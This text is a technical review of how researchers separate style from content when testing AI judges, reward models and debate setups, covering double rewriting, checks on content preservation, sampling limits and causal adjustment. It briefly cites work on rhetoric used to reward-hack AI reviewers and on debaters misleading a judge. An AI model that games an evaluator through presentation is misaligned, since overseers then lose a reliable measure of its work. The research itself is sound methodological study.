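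The smaller effect of helpfulness under RATE is therefore weak evidence that the plain comparison was wrong. Lost information matters less when measuring the effect of length. If GPT-4o deletes facts from a long answer and then pads it out again, both rewrites lack the same facts and differ mainly in padding, which is close to a pure difference in length. The estimate is wrong if GPT-4o adds new facts.

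Some texts have no clear version of the feature to change. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases, and kept only collections of texts in which the feature made sense.

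The assumption that the two parts of a score add up can also fail. For example, a judge might give any text with typos a 3, and give tidy texts a 6 if they are cautious and a 7 if they are confident. The double rewrite would show that confidence adds one point, even though it adds nothing to the originals with typos. This is a greater concern for judges that rate texts from 1 to 10, because a text already rated highly has little room to improve.

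### How later studies handle rewriting errors

To make their pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o exaggerate a feature of an answer and then reverse the change. For one of the five features, vagueness, the instructions asked for different content. GPT-4o first had to cover a wider range of points in little detail, then pick the most relevant point and explain it in more depth. The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Rewriting twice can't separate style from content here, because the change of content was deliberate.

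Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often each version won, but the proof behind RATE is about average scores. Accidental changes that cancel out in an average can still decide individual comparisons. Like noise in the ratings, they can make a real preference look weaker.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* raised and lowered a feature separately in research papers. This takes only one rewrite per version, so there is less risk of losing content, but it doesn't remove errors that depend on whether the feature is raised or lowered.

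He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, criticize earlier methods, including RATE, for testing only features that researchers choose in advance and for needing new rewrites for every example. They trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. To test a proposed feature, they added it to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The feature passed only if the lower score rose and the higher score fell.

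Testing a feature by both adding and removing it guards against a rewriter whose tidying raises every score, because the score would then rise even when the feature was removed. In a test on one reward model with features proposed by GPT-4o, 45.6% of the features raised the score when added, but only 35.6% also lowered it when removed, so more than a fifth of the features that seemed to work when added failed the second check. However, the test always starts with a low score and a high score, so regression to the mean could move both in the expected direction even if the feature has no effect.

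*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of shared errors inside the reward model. It uses lengthening and shortening rewrites to find the internal pattern that represents length, and it separately captures changes common to all the rewrites so that these don't count as length. Editing five reward models this way raised their average accuracy on a hard version of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%. The improvement comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much handling shared changes separately contributed.

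Other recent methods still compare originals with single rewrites. One of them, *DynaCF* (2026), measures a reward model's sensitivity to style by removing features such as formatting and wordiness from the better of two answers, then recording how much its lead over the other answer changes. Because the measure ignores whether the lead grew or shrank, accidental changes in opposite directions don't cancel out, and they make the reward model look more sensitive to style than it is.

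Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, use single rewrites to make panels of AI judges more reliable. They record how each judge's scores change when a text's surface features change, then combine the scores to reduce those features' influence. This cut the average error by up to 26.8% compared with the best existing method on each dataset. If the rewriter also tidies the text, the effect of the tidying becomes part of the correction, but that may do little harm when the goal is to make judges less sensitive to presentation in general. Losing content would be worse, because the correction could then reduce the influence of real differences in quality. Shin and Sala discard rewrites that fail automatic checks, and they make some changes by rule, such as adding formatting symbols or swapping the order of two answers. A rule that only adds symbols can't correct a typo or drop a fact, so there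 is no rewriting error to cancel.

Such rules are harder to write for confidence, tone or length, and researchers usually depend on a model's rewrites. Reber and colleagues advise them to read samples and revise the instructions until only the intended feature changes. But *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) shows that a change in meaning can be easier to miss when more of the text is reworded. Four language models checked passages in which one word had changed the claim, such as "often" becoming "always". They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the rest of the passage was also reworded. A second rewrite won't cancel such changes if the rewriter makes them mainly in one direction, for example when making a text more confident.

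## How researchers check that the content stayed the same

Because rewriting twice can't cancel every change of content, researchers also have to check the rewrites. They have many ways to do this, and each misses different changes. For example, they might need to check rewrites of this invented sentence: "The drug cut deaths by 12% in a trial of 400 people."

In one altered version, the drug "may have cut" deaths. Another changes 12% to 21%, and a third omits the sample size ("of 400 people"). "Among 400 trial participants, the drug reduced mortality by 12%" is a faithful rewording. A good check should flag the three altered versions and pass the rewording. Researchers studying hedging add "may have" on purpose, but they still need to know whether their check can detect it. The table shows what to expect from each check.

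| Check | Adds "may have" | 12% becomes 21% | Drops sample size | Faithful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Usually passes | Usually passes | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| Word overlap | Passes | Passes | Usually passes | Often flags |
| Does the original support the rewrite? | Passes | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| Does the rewrite support the original? | Flags | Flags | Flags | Passes |
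| Human similarity rating | Flags if noticed | Flags if noticed | Flags if noticed | Passes |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | Flags if certainty is recorded | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| Comparison of numbers | Passes | Flags | Flags | Passes |

### Similarity scores

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, a and b, point in the same direction:

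cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ... + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

All the versions of the drug sentence concern a drug, deaths and a trial, so they should all get high similarity scores. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a program that compares an instruction with its rewrite and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The program missed all 56 changes of meaning. In one, "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", and the similarity was still 0.96.

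A stricter cutoff would not have helped, because altered instructions often scored as more similar to the original than faithful rewrites did. In one of the two test collections, faithful rewrites scored higher than instructions with a changed number or unit in only 6.7% of comparisons, and higher than instructions with changes such as "must" to "should" in 12.5%. Guessing would give 50%. The collections were small and came from one project, and some other embedding models did considerably better.

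Embeddings in general represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. The models had to match each question with the right one of two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. They were right 54% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. The task is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, but the result suggests that the vectors hold little information about what a number means.

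Similarity scores can also miss changes in certainty. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a widely used model rated "Global warming is real" as slightly closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After the researchers retrained the model, the scores were 0.39 and 0.85. But the retraining also taught it to place hedged sentences close to plain ones, so it may be no better at flagging hedges such as "may have".

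Word-overlap scores are simpler. One such score divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both. The rewrite with "may have" scores 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86, the one with 21% scores 0.85, and the one without the sample size scores 0.75. The faithful rewording scores only 0.38. The score ranks these four rewrites in almost the reverse of the correct order.

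*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) surveyed 45 papers on style transfer, which is automatic rewriting in another style. Their most common measure of content was BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) proposed hiding the style words before comparing two texts, which on average brought its best measure closer to human ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues similarly removed hedges and boosters before scoring factual consistency.

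### Why similarity scores can look reliable

Researchers kept using these scores partly because they often match human ratings. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) compared several measures with human ratings of how well rewrites kept their content. The researchers used existing collections of rewrites, then built a test of 500 more, many with deliberate errors. The table gives each measure's correlation with the human ratings.

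| Measure | How it works | Existing rewrites | Test with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Matches sequences of words | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | Compares whole-sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | Matches words by their embeddings | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | Uses a model trained to score similarity | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | Asks questions about both texts and compares the answers | 0.41 | 0.21 |
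| Llama 3 70B | Rates content from 1 to 5, knowing the intended style | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Pauli and colleagues think that in the existing collections of rewrites, the good ones happened to stay closer to the original wording than the bad ones. A measure of wording would then appear to measure content. To separate the two, their own test includes two rewrites of each original sentence. One changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and the other changes the style less but contains an error.

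The near-zero correlations probably make embeddings look worse than they are, because the faulty rewrites in this test were designed to stay closer to the original wording. Frias found that when texts with the opposite meaning shared more words with the original than faithful texts did, embedding models ranked every pair incorrectly in 13 of 18 tests. When word overlap was balanced, they ranked between 44% and 82% of pairs correctly.

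But style experiments may often resemble the unbalanced test. Adding "may have" to a claim changes its meaning with only two words, while a rewording that keeps the meaning can change most of the sentence.

### Entailment and factual consistency

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers can therefore use models trained to recognize entailment to detect changed claims rather than changed words, but the result depends on which direction they test. Suppose the original text is "The drug cut deaths by 12% in a trial of 400 people." It entails a version that leaves out the number of people and a version that says the drug "may have" cut deaths, but neither version entails the original. Of the three changes, only changing 12% to 21% fails the test in both directions.

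If researchers check only whether the original supports the rewrite, they will miss lost details and weakened claims. If they check only whether the rewrite supports the original, they will miss additions, such as a second trial that isn't in the original.

AlignScore, the factual-consistency model that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used, builds on the same idea. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the text being checked into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these scores.

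Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran AlignScore in both directions and averaged the two scores. Averaging can hide an omission, because a rewrite that scores 0.99 in one direction and 0.81 in the other still averages 0.90. The cautious papers averaged 0.895. Separate scores would have shown whether these papers mainly gave less support for the original claims, as expected from hedging, or also added new claims.

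These models also make mistakes. Several early entailment models tested in *EQUATE* (2019), a test of reasoning about quantities, did worse on average than a program that always gives the most common answer. Newer models may handle numbers better, but one that Frias tried in place of embeddings did barely better than guessing on a separately written set of texts.

Harmless rewording can also lower a score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared how scores on six measures changed after errors were corrected and after rewording that kept the facts. On some measures, including AlignScore, the rewording could change scores more than the corrections did. Adding an empty phrase to a summary raised its score on most of the measures. In a similar test on long documents, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency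 Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, found that AlignScore dropped sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased. A low score is therefore a reason to read a rewrite, but it doesn't prove that the content changed.

The most robust measure in Ramprasad and Wallace's test was GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model told to rate consistency. Another such model, Llama 3 70B, did best in the test with planted errors. But these models may rely on information from their training instead of the source. In about 3% of cases where the source contained false information, GPT-4o mini rated a true summary that contradicted the source above a false one that matched it. When the source was accurate, it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. Experiments on debate also need rewrites of wrong arguments, and a checker like this might rate a rewrite as consistent even though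 it corrected the argument.

### Human readers and lists of claims

A careful reader can notice any of the changes to the drug sentence, and readers can agree fairly well on how much content a rewrite has kept. In the study by Pauli and colleagues, the three people who rated each text reached an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But those rewrites were single sentences, and changes are harder to notice in a long paper. There, 21% looks as plausible as 12%, and a reader will notice the change only by comparing the two versions line by line.

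A single rating also gives little information about what changed. If a rewrite leaves out a study's sample size, a rater might consider the change minor, but it could still matter to a judge weighing the evidence.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) is an example of how limited such checks can be. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for wrong answers to 1,236 questions, along with politer versions and versions with added statistics. One person then rated the overall quality of the messages for 30 of the questions, about 900 texts in all. The average rating was 4.38 out of 5, and none of the 30 questions scored below 3.

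This rating measures quality, so it can't show whether the polite messages made the same case as the originals. The reader found some problems, including contradictory statistics. Huang and colleagues argue that such flaws make the messages less persuasive, so their results understate how easily models are persuaded. That is reasonable for the overall result, but flaws in one kind of message would distort a comparison between kinds.

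Readers have a more definite task when they compare the texts claim by claim. They break the original into separate claims, mark each one as kept, changed or missing, and then look for additions. The drug sentence has at least four claims: the drug cut deaths, the reduction was 12%, the evidence came from a trial, and the trial had 400 people. The list makes a missing sample size obvious, but readers will catch "may have" only if the list also records how certain each claim is. Searching for hedge words is not enough, because a sentence can express doubt without them. Truong and colleagues cite one saying that further research is needed to understand whether a relationship is causal.

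A language model can do this checking on a larger scale, but people must also check its errors. Mujahid and colleagues found that automatic measures became less reliable for claims that overlapped with many parts of a long document, as claims in summaries and conclusions often do.

### Structural checks, templates and edits by rule

A simple program can extract every number from two texts and compare the lists. If the original sentence is "The drug cut deaths by 12% in a trial of 400 people," the program would catch a rewrite that changes 12% to 21% or leaves out the sample size. It would miss a change from "cut" to "may have cut", or from deaths to hospital stays, because the numbers would still match.

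The structural checks in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* did not cover ordinary numbers in the text, so they could have missed a change from 12% to 21%.

Other researchers try to prevent unwanted changes instead of detecting them. Some use a fixed template, such as "The drug [cut / may have cut] deaths by 12% in a trial of 400 people", in which only the bracketed words vary. Others use a program that makes only the edits its rules allow. Both methods avoid the unplanned changes a language model can make when it rewrites a text, but the permitted edits can still alter the meaning.

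In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used rules to study how typos and informal spelling affect AI judges. They started with 3,822 short passages about two named people. In one, the question is who lacked stamina, and the only information is that one of two employees was exhausted by noon. Four language models decided whether each passage pointed to one person, the other or neither.

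The program then added noise at several levels. Its typo rule picked words at random and replaced a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard, swapped two letters or deleted one. Other rules removed punctuation, changed "you" to "u", stretched words and added endings such as "lol" or "idk".

When about three words in ten had typos, Llama 3.1 8B changed 10.7% of its verdicts. It switched from "neither" to naming someone in 240 cases and did the reverse in only 2. GPT-5.4 changed 1.7% of its verdicts, with 30 cases in one direction and 24 in the other.

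Ryu and colleagues ran no human check on the noisy passages and call the preservation of meaning "a property of the construction rather than one we verified". The rules don't add or remove facts about the two people, which is good reason to think mild noise preserves meaning. But at the highest setting, "Debra Reeves" became "Derba Reevea" in one passage, and the judge's task depends on matching the name to one of the options. The ending "idk" ("I don't know") also changes the content because it is a hedge, though it should push judges toward "neither" and so can't easily explain the main result. Ryu and colleagues could have tested the assumption directly by asking people whom a sample of the noisy passages pointed to.

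The same typo rule could change the content of the drug sentence unless the program skipped numbers. Swapping two characters could turn 12% into 21%, and deleting one could turn 400 into 40.

Templates also give less variety than you would expect from the number of texts. The 3,822 passages came from only 42 questions, each used with 91 pairs of names. Ryu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis separately for each question. With all three basic kinds of noise combined, Llama's shift toward naming someone appeared in 41 of the 42 questions.

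### One altered claim in a long text

Most automatic checks average over sentences or passages, so a serious error in one place hardly affects the result. Suppose a paper has 200 sentences, and 199 of them score 0.98 for consistency. In the other sentence, the rewrite changed 12% to 21%, and it scores 0.10. The average is still high, at 0.976.

Two sentences can have a high embedding similarity even when their meanings differ. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example sentence of more than 40 words about a grant program. Adding "not" to "may be available" reverses the sentence's main point, but the embedding similarity between the two versions is 0.98.

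Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared passages instead of whole papers because long texts can inflate embedding similarity. That makes each comparison more sensitive, but they still averaged the results, which can hide a single altered claim. Also reporting the lowest scores, and reading the passages that received them, would give a better chance of finding such a claim, though many of those passages will be harmless rewordings.

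### How many errors a clean sample can miss

Suppose researchers read 50 rewrites, chosen at random from a large set, and find no change of content. If a share p of all the rewrites is altered, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)⁵⁰

If 1% of the rewrites changed the argument's content, a random sample of 50 would include none of them 61% of the time. If 3% did, the sample would still include none 22% of the time. That chance falls to 5% only when 5.8% of the rewrites are altered, so if researchers find no altered rewrites in a sample of 50, up to about 5.8% of the full set could still be altered, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a sample of 30, the limit is about 9.5%. Lowering it to 1% would take a sample of about 300 with no altered rewrites.

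This assumes that the readers notice every change. If they notice only 80%, the limit for a sample of 50 rises from 58 to about 73.

### Equivalence margins

Researchers sometimes conclude that the content is the same because ratings of the original and rewritten texts don't differ significantly, but a small study can easily miss a real difference. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider harmless. They then have to show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

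In this invented example, readers see one version of each text and rate the strength of its evidence from 1 to 7. The equivalence margin is 0.2 points in either direction. Equivalence tests usually use a 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to a one-sided 5% test at each end of the margin.

| Study | Difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.10 | −0.45 to 0.25 | No | Not shown |
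| Large | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Very large | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.06 | Yes | Yes |

The small study found no significant difference, but the rewrites could have lost almost half a point. The very large study found a real difference that is too small to matter by the standard chosen in advance.

Equivalence tests can't replace reading individual rewrites, because the averages can match even when some rewrites change the content. For example, if the rewriter strengthens half of the claims and weakens the other half, the average may not change.

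### Planting known changes

The most direct way to find out what a check misses is to plant errors in faithful rewrites and count how many it catches. Researchers can, for example, change a number in some rewrites and drop a sample size in others. They can also run the check on harmless rewordings to see how often it raises a false alarm. Human readers can be tested the same way, as long as they don't know which rewrites contain the planted errors.

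The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Frias tried to repair the embedding check by taking word overlap into account. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the revised check scored 0.75 on the texts used to develop it and 0.53 on texts written separately.

Planted changes can also help researchers choose a margin, because they show how much an undetected error could affect the verdict. Suppose that changing 12% to 21% raises a judge's score by one point, and that checkers find no such change in a sample of 50 confident rewrites. Up to 5.8% of all the confident rewrites could still contain one. If every error favored the confident version, errors could add up to 0.058 points to the average. That would be nearly half of a style effect of 0.12 points, but just over a tenth of an effect of 0.5 points.

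## When a change of style is also a change of substance

A basic objection to these experiments is that some features of style carry information, and careful checking of rewrites doesn't fully answer it. A hedge weakens a claim. Emphasis shows which results the writer considers important, and tone can suggest how competent or honest the writer is. A judge that responds to these features may be using relevant information rather than showing a bias.

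The objection combines three problems. One is that the rewrite sometimes changes the claim, as adding "may have" does, and a judge then has good reason to respond to the difference.

In other cases the claims stay the same, but readers infer new facts from the style. Survey researchers have the same problem. Suppose a survey describes a country as either a democracy or a dictatorship, to test whether people are less willing to attack democracies. People may assume that the democracy is also richer, or an ally, and respond to that instead. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call this a failure of information equivalence, because the two versions give readers different beliefs about facts that the researchers meant to hold fixed. Van Zant and Berger's recordings had this problem, since listeners took a confident tone as a sign that the speaker liked the task.

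Finally, some features can't vary without content. A personal story needs events, and a detailed explanation needs details.

Better editing can fix a claim that a change of style has altered, but it can't stop readers from drawing inferences from the style. It also can't separate a stylistic feature from the content when the feature consists of that content.

### One false fact in 19 wordings

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tests how the wording of a false statement affects whether language models accept it. The test, EoBench, starts from 3,462 facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". For each fact, templates express a false alternative (here, that the capital is London) in 19 ways, which gives 65,778 statements.

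After each statement, the model answered two questions: whether Paris is the capital of France, and whether London is. A model that answered no and then yes had followed the statement. One that answered yes and then no had kept to its own knowledge. The main measure is

context-following rate = statements followed ÷ (statements followed + statements resisted)

The rate excludes inconsistent answers, as a preference ratio excludes ties. If a model follows 30 statements, resists 50 and answers 20 inconsistently, its rate is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%.

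The 18 models had between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. Du and colleagues dropped two that got too few of the facts right, and tested each of the other 16 only on facts it had gotten right without the false statement. They then averaged each wording's rank over the 16 models. Six wordings ranked significantly higher than they would have in a random order, and four ranked significantly lower.

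| Wording | Example | Rank | Does it assert that London is the capital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." | High | Yes |
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | High | Yes |
| Formal | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London." | High | Yes |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept the truth that London is the capital of France!" | High | Yes |
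| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | High | Yes, and it names a source |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France." | High | No, it asks the model to assume so |
| Question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Low | Only by suggestion |
| Weak certainty | "The capital of France might be London." | Low | Only as a possibility |
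| Belief report | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Low | No |
| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't Germany's capital, London would be France's." | Low | No |

Du and colleagues describe the 19 wordings as expressions of the same content, but the last column shows that they make different claims, which makes much of the resistance sensible. Saying that the capital of France "might be" London gives little reason to abandon a well-known fact. A sentence that begins "My brother believes" can be true even when the brother is wrong. The counterfactual is about a world in which Berlin isn't Germany's capital, so it makes no claim about the real capital of France.

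It can also be reasonable for a model to go along with some of the persuasive wordings. A model that has just read "Suppose London is the capital of France" may answer the next question within that assumption, as a person would in a puzzle. A command to remember something can work the same way. The reference to the World Factbook adds false evidence, but a model that can't look it up has some reason to trust it.

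Responding to a child-directed tone is harder for a model to justify, because "Okay sweetie" adds no evidence and doesn't set up a hypothetical. The models may have learned from their training data that adults mostly tell children basic truths, though adults also tell them fictions such as the tooth fairy. Tone may not account for the whole effect. In another child-directed example, the speaker asks where the French king lives and answers, "That's right, in London!" Because "that's right" endorses the false answer, this version doesn't test tone alone.

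Statements of strong certainty, such as "The capital of France is definitely London", are on neither list. Weak certainty made a false claim less persuasive, but strong certainty made no clear difference. Hedges and boosters had similar effects in research papers.

The results reveal little about the size of these effects, because they concern ranks and are compared with a random order instead of the plain statement. Every statement was also false, and the models could already answer correctly, so the best response was always to ignore the statement. The test therefore can't show whether relying on a named authority, for example, helps a model with questions it can't answer alone. Testing that would require a mix of true and false statements about such questions.

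Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models tended to follow the statements less often than smaller ones. In some model families, the differences between groups of wordings also grew with model size. This could mean that larger models interpret more accurately what each wording claims, or that tone affects them more. The Qwen3 chat models followed the statements at high rates in every group except the one that attributes the claim to someone, such as a brother or an unnamed source, where a lower rate is at least partly sensible.

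### When a judge has the full evidence

A judge who can see all the evidence should not need cues from tone. In an invented example, debaters sound confident when giving 90% of their correct answers and 60% of their incorrect ones. A judge who starts at 50% and has no other information should become 60% sure that a confident answer is correct, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A judge who has checked the reasoning and is already 99% sure should move only to about 99.3%. If the tone reflects only reasoning the judge has already checked, it should have no effect.

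This reply works for a short proof that the judge can follow line by line. It also applies to the soundness scores in the study of six kinds of rhetoric, because the reviewers could see the same experiments in both versions.

The reply fails when the writer knows something the text leaves out. A researcher might write "may improve" because an unreported repeat of the experiment failed. A reviewer who doesn't know about the repeat is still right to take the hedge seriously. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Claude added hedges without any such knowledge, but the reviewing models had no way to know that.

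A judge that has the evidence but doesn't check it still depends on how the two sides present it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judges saw both the task and the proposed answer. Weaker judges tried to verify the answer less often, and when they tried, they more often produced a rationalization or a made-up check. One judge, gpt-oss, tried to verify the answer in 67 to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31% with one, possibly because it left the checking to the critic.

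Many debate experiments withhold evidence from the judge to imitate situations where the judge knows less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine. Without this quotation system, a model judge was less accurate, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Model judges also found longer arguments more persuasive. A judge who cannot read the text has more reason to rely on cues such as length and tone, which the debaters control.

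The readers in the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues also lacked the full evidence, since they knew only the facts that each side presented. Of the 369 readers, 242 explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the idea that attention to evidence protects a judge, although people who look for physical evidence may be better judges anyway.

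Readers can also infer something bad from style. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical device chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63%. Liu and colleagues asked about the devices only after the verdict, so some readers may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

### Adjusting for other features of a text

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, offer a statistical remedy for texts that differ in several ways at once. Their main example is whether voters prefer political candidates with a military background. Biographies that mention military service may also differ in length, education and family details, so a plain comparison would mix these effects. The method has six steps:

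1. An open-source language model writes the biographies, or repeats existing ones word for word.
2. Each participant rates randomly assigned biographies.
3. The researchers record which biographies mention military service and save the model's internal representation of each one. For the version of Llama 3 they used, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
4. A neural network turns these numbers into a shorter summary of the other features that affect ratings. It also predicts how people would rate each biography with and without military service.
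5. A second model uses the summary to estimate how likely such a biography is to mention military service. This probability is the propensity score.
6. The researchers combine the predictions, the actual ratings and the propensity scores into one estimate.

Even when the model only repeats a text, the first step is used to obtain the numbers that produced the text. With the model's randomness turned off, these numbers fully determine the words, so they contain every feature of the text that could have influenced a reader.

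The researchers can't hold all 4,096 numbers fixed, because then the two biographies would be identical, including in whether they mention military service. The shorter summary is meant to keep the other features and leave out the one under study.

In the last step, a biography that mentions military service contributes

(predicted rating with service − predicted rating without) + (actual rating − predicted rating with service) ÷ propensity score

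Biographies without military service have a matching formula, and the estimate is the average contribution of all biographies, with and without service. The second term corrects errors in the predictions. Suppose a biography with military service has a predicted rating of 60 with service and 55 without, and its actual rating is 62. If its propensity score is 0.5, it contributes 5 + 2 ÷ 0.5 = 9. If its propensity score is 0.01, it contributes 5 + 2 ÷ 0.01 = 205, although the rating scale only goes up to 100. The method therefore needs biographies that are similar in other respects, some with military service and some without.

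Imai and Nakamura applied the method to 5,291 ratings of real candidates' biographies from an earlier experiment. Military service raised the ratings by an estimated 4.9 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods estimated the effect at −4.3 points and an implausible 45.7 points.

### Features that no adjustment can separate

The method works only if researchers can change the feature of interest without changing the other features that affect ratings, and if those other features do not completely determine whether the feature of interest is present.

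Imai and Nakamura illustrate this with pronouns. Changing "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" changes the gender but not the profession, so the two can be separated even if they are correlated in a set of sentences. But changing "Mrs. Park" to "Mr. Park" in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", so nobody can measure the effect of the title while holding the pronoun fixed.

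They also ran simulations in which the feature of interest and another influential feature were overlapping topics, both marked by words such as "college" and "senator". All the methods, including their own, did badly. Many of the estimated propensity scores were close to zero, which at least gives researchers a warning.

Hedges have the same problem as "Mrs. Park". In "The drug may have cut deaths", the words "may have" make the sentence cautious and also weaken the claim. No sentence has this hedge and still makes the full claim, so a larger sample would not separate the effect of the cautious wording from the effect of the weaker claim. Adjusting for the strength of the claim would remove the effect of the hedge too. Scope and some evidence framing have the same problem. Bold type and typos are much easier to separate from content.

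Imai and Nakamura suggest another check, in which a person or a language model changes only the feature of interest and new participants rate the results. If the estimated effect is close to the original estimate, the feature is probably separable. But the rewrite must be faithful, and the errors that depend on the direction of rewriting can affect this check too.

Adjusting for features of the text can't restore information equivalence either. If a confident tone makes readers think the author is competent, holding the rest of the text fixed doesn't remove that belief.

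An extension of the method deals with readers who perceive the same text differently. It uses the feature's actual presence to estimate the effect of perceiving it, among people who notice the feature only when it is there. This requires the feature to affect ratings only through that perception, but Imai and Nakamura acknowledge that a feature may influence people who don't notice it. Tone adds a further difficulty, because a confident voice can affect how honest and enthusiastic the speaker seems, as well as how confident.

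Researchers can address such inferences more directly by giving every reader the same facts about the author, or by telling readers that the wording was chosen at random. If readers believe this and still prefer the confident version, it is much harder to argue that they are using tone as evidence. Researchers can also ask what readers inferred, preferably after readers have judged the argument, because asking earlier draws attention to the stylistic feature being tested.

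### Changing a feature inside the language model

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) changed features inside a model as it wrote, instead of asking it for a rewrite. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. Strengthening a feature pushes the text toward the corresponding concept. They tested 25 strengths and produced 607,500 texts.

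This gives finer control than an instruction, but strengthening one feature tends to change others. Feldman and colleagues wanted to use embeddings to adjust for these side effects. They found that the full embeddings almost perfectly predicted whether a text was high or low in the target feature, so adjusting for everything in the embedding would again leave nothing to compare.

Their solution is to predict each number in the embedding from the target feature, subtract the prediction, and adjust only for what remains. They prove a limit on the error that imperfect controls can cause:

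error ≤ 2 × L × δ

Here L is how strongly the outcome responds to the text's other features, and δ is how much those features still differ between the two groups after adjustment. If one unit of difference can change a rating by at most 3 points and the remaining difference is 0.1 units, the error is at most 0.6 points.

The subtraction can also remove what researchers most need to adjust for. Suppose that making a text more confident always makes it 20 words longer. The target feature then predicts those 20 words, so the method subtracts them from the recorded length. The adjusted data no longer show that the confident texts are longer, so the method counts any effect of the extra words as an effect of confidence. In the formula, δ would be large.

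In simulations with a known effect, the method greatly reduced error compared with using the full embeddings. But Feldman and colleagues generated the simulated outcomes from the embeddings left after subtraction, so side effects that the subtraction had removed could not influence the outcome. This made the test easier than a real experiment would be.

In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) search for the feature of a text that has the largest effect. In their example, a university instructor wants a course description that attracts more students. The instructor first decides what must stay fixed, such as the topic and prerequisites, and the search covers only what can change, such as how formal or concrete the description is. This is useful for someone who wants advice on writing. But treating concreteness as style doesn't guarantee that the content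 stays fixed, since a more concrete description may tell students more about the course.

### Rewriting one side of a debate

Wording can also be a move in a debate. A debater who writes "I accept that the trial was small" has made a concession that the opponent can build on. A confident rewrite that drops that sentence changes what the two sides are arguing about.

Replies often depend on exact words too. A single patient who didn't recover refutes the claim that a drug "always" works, but not the claim that it "often" works. If researchers change "often" to "always" but keep the opponent's original reply, the debater escapes an objection that a real opponent would probably have raised. If they change "always" to "often", the opponent seems to attack a claim that nobody made. Overclaiming is riskier in a debate than in a paper because an opponent can object, and an experiment with fixed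 replies leaves out that risk.

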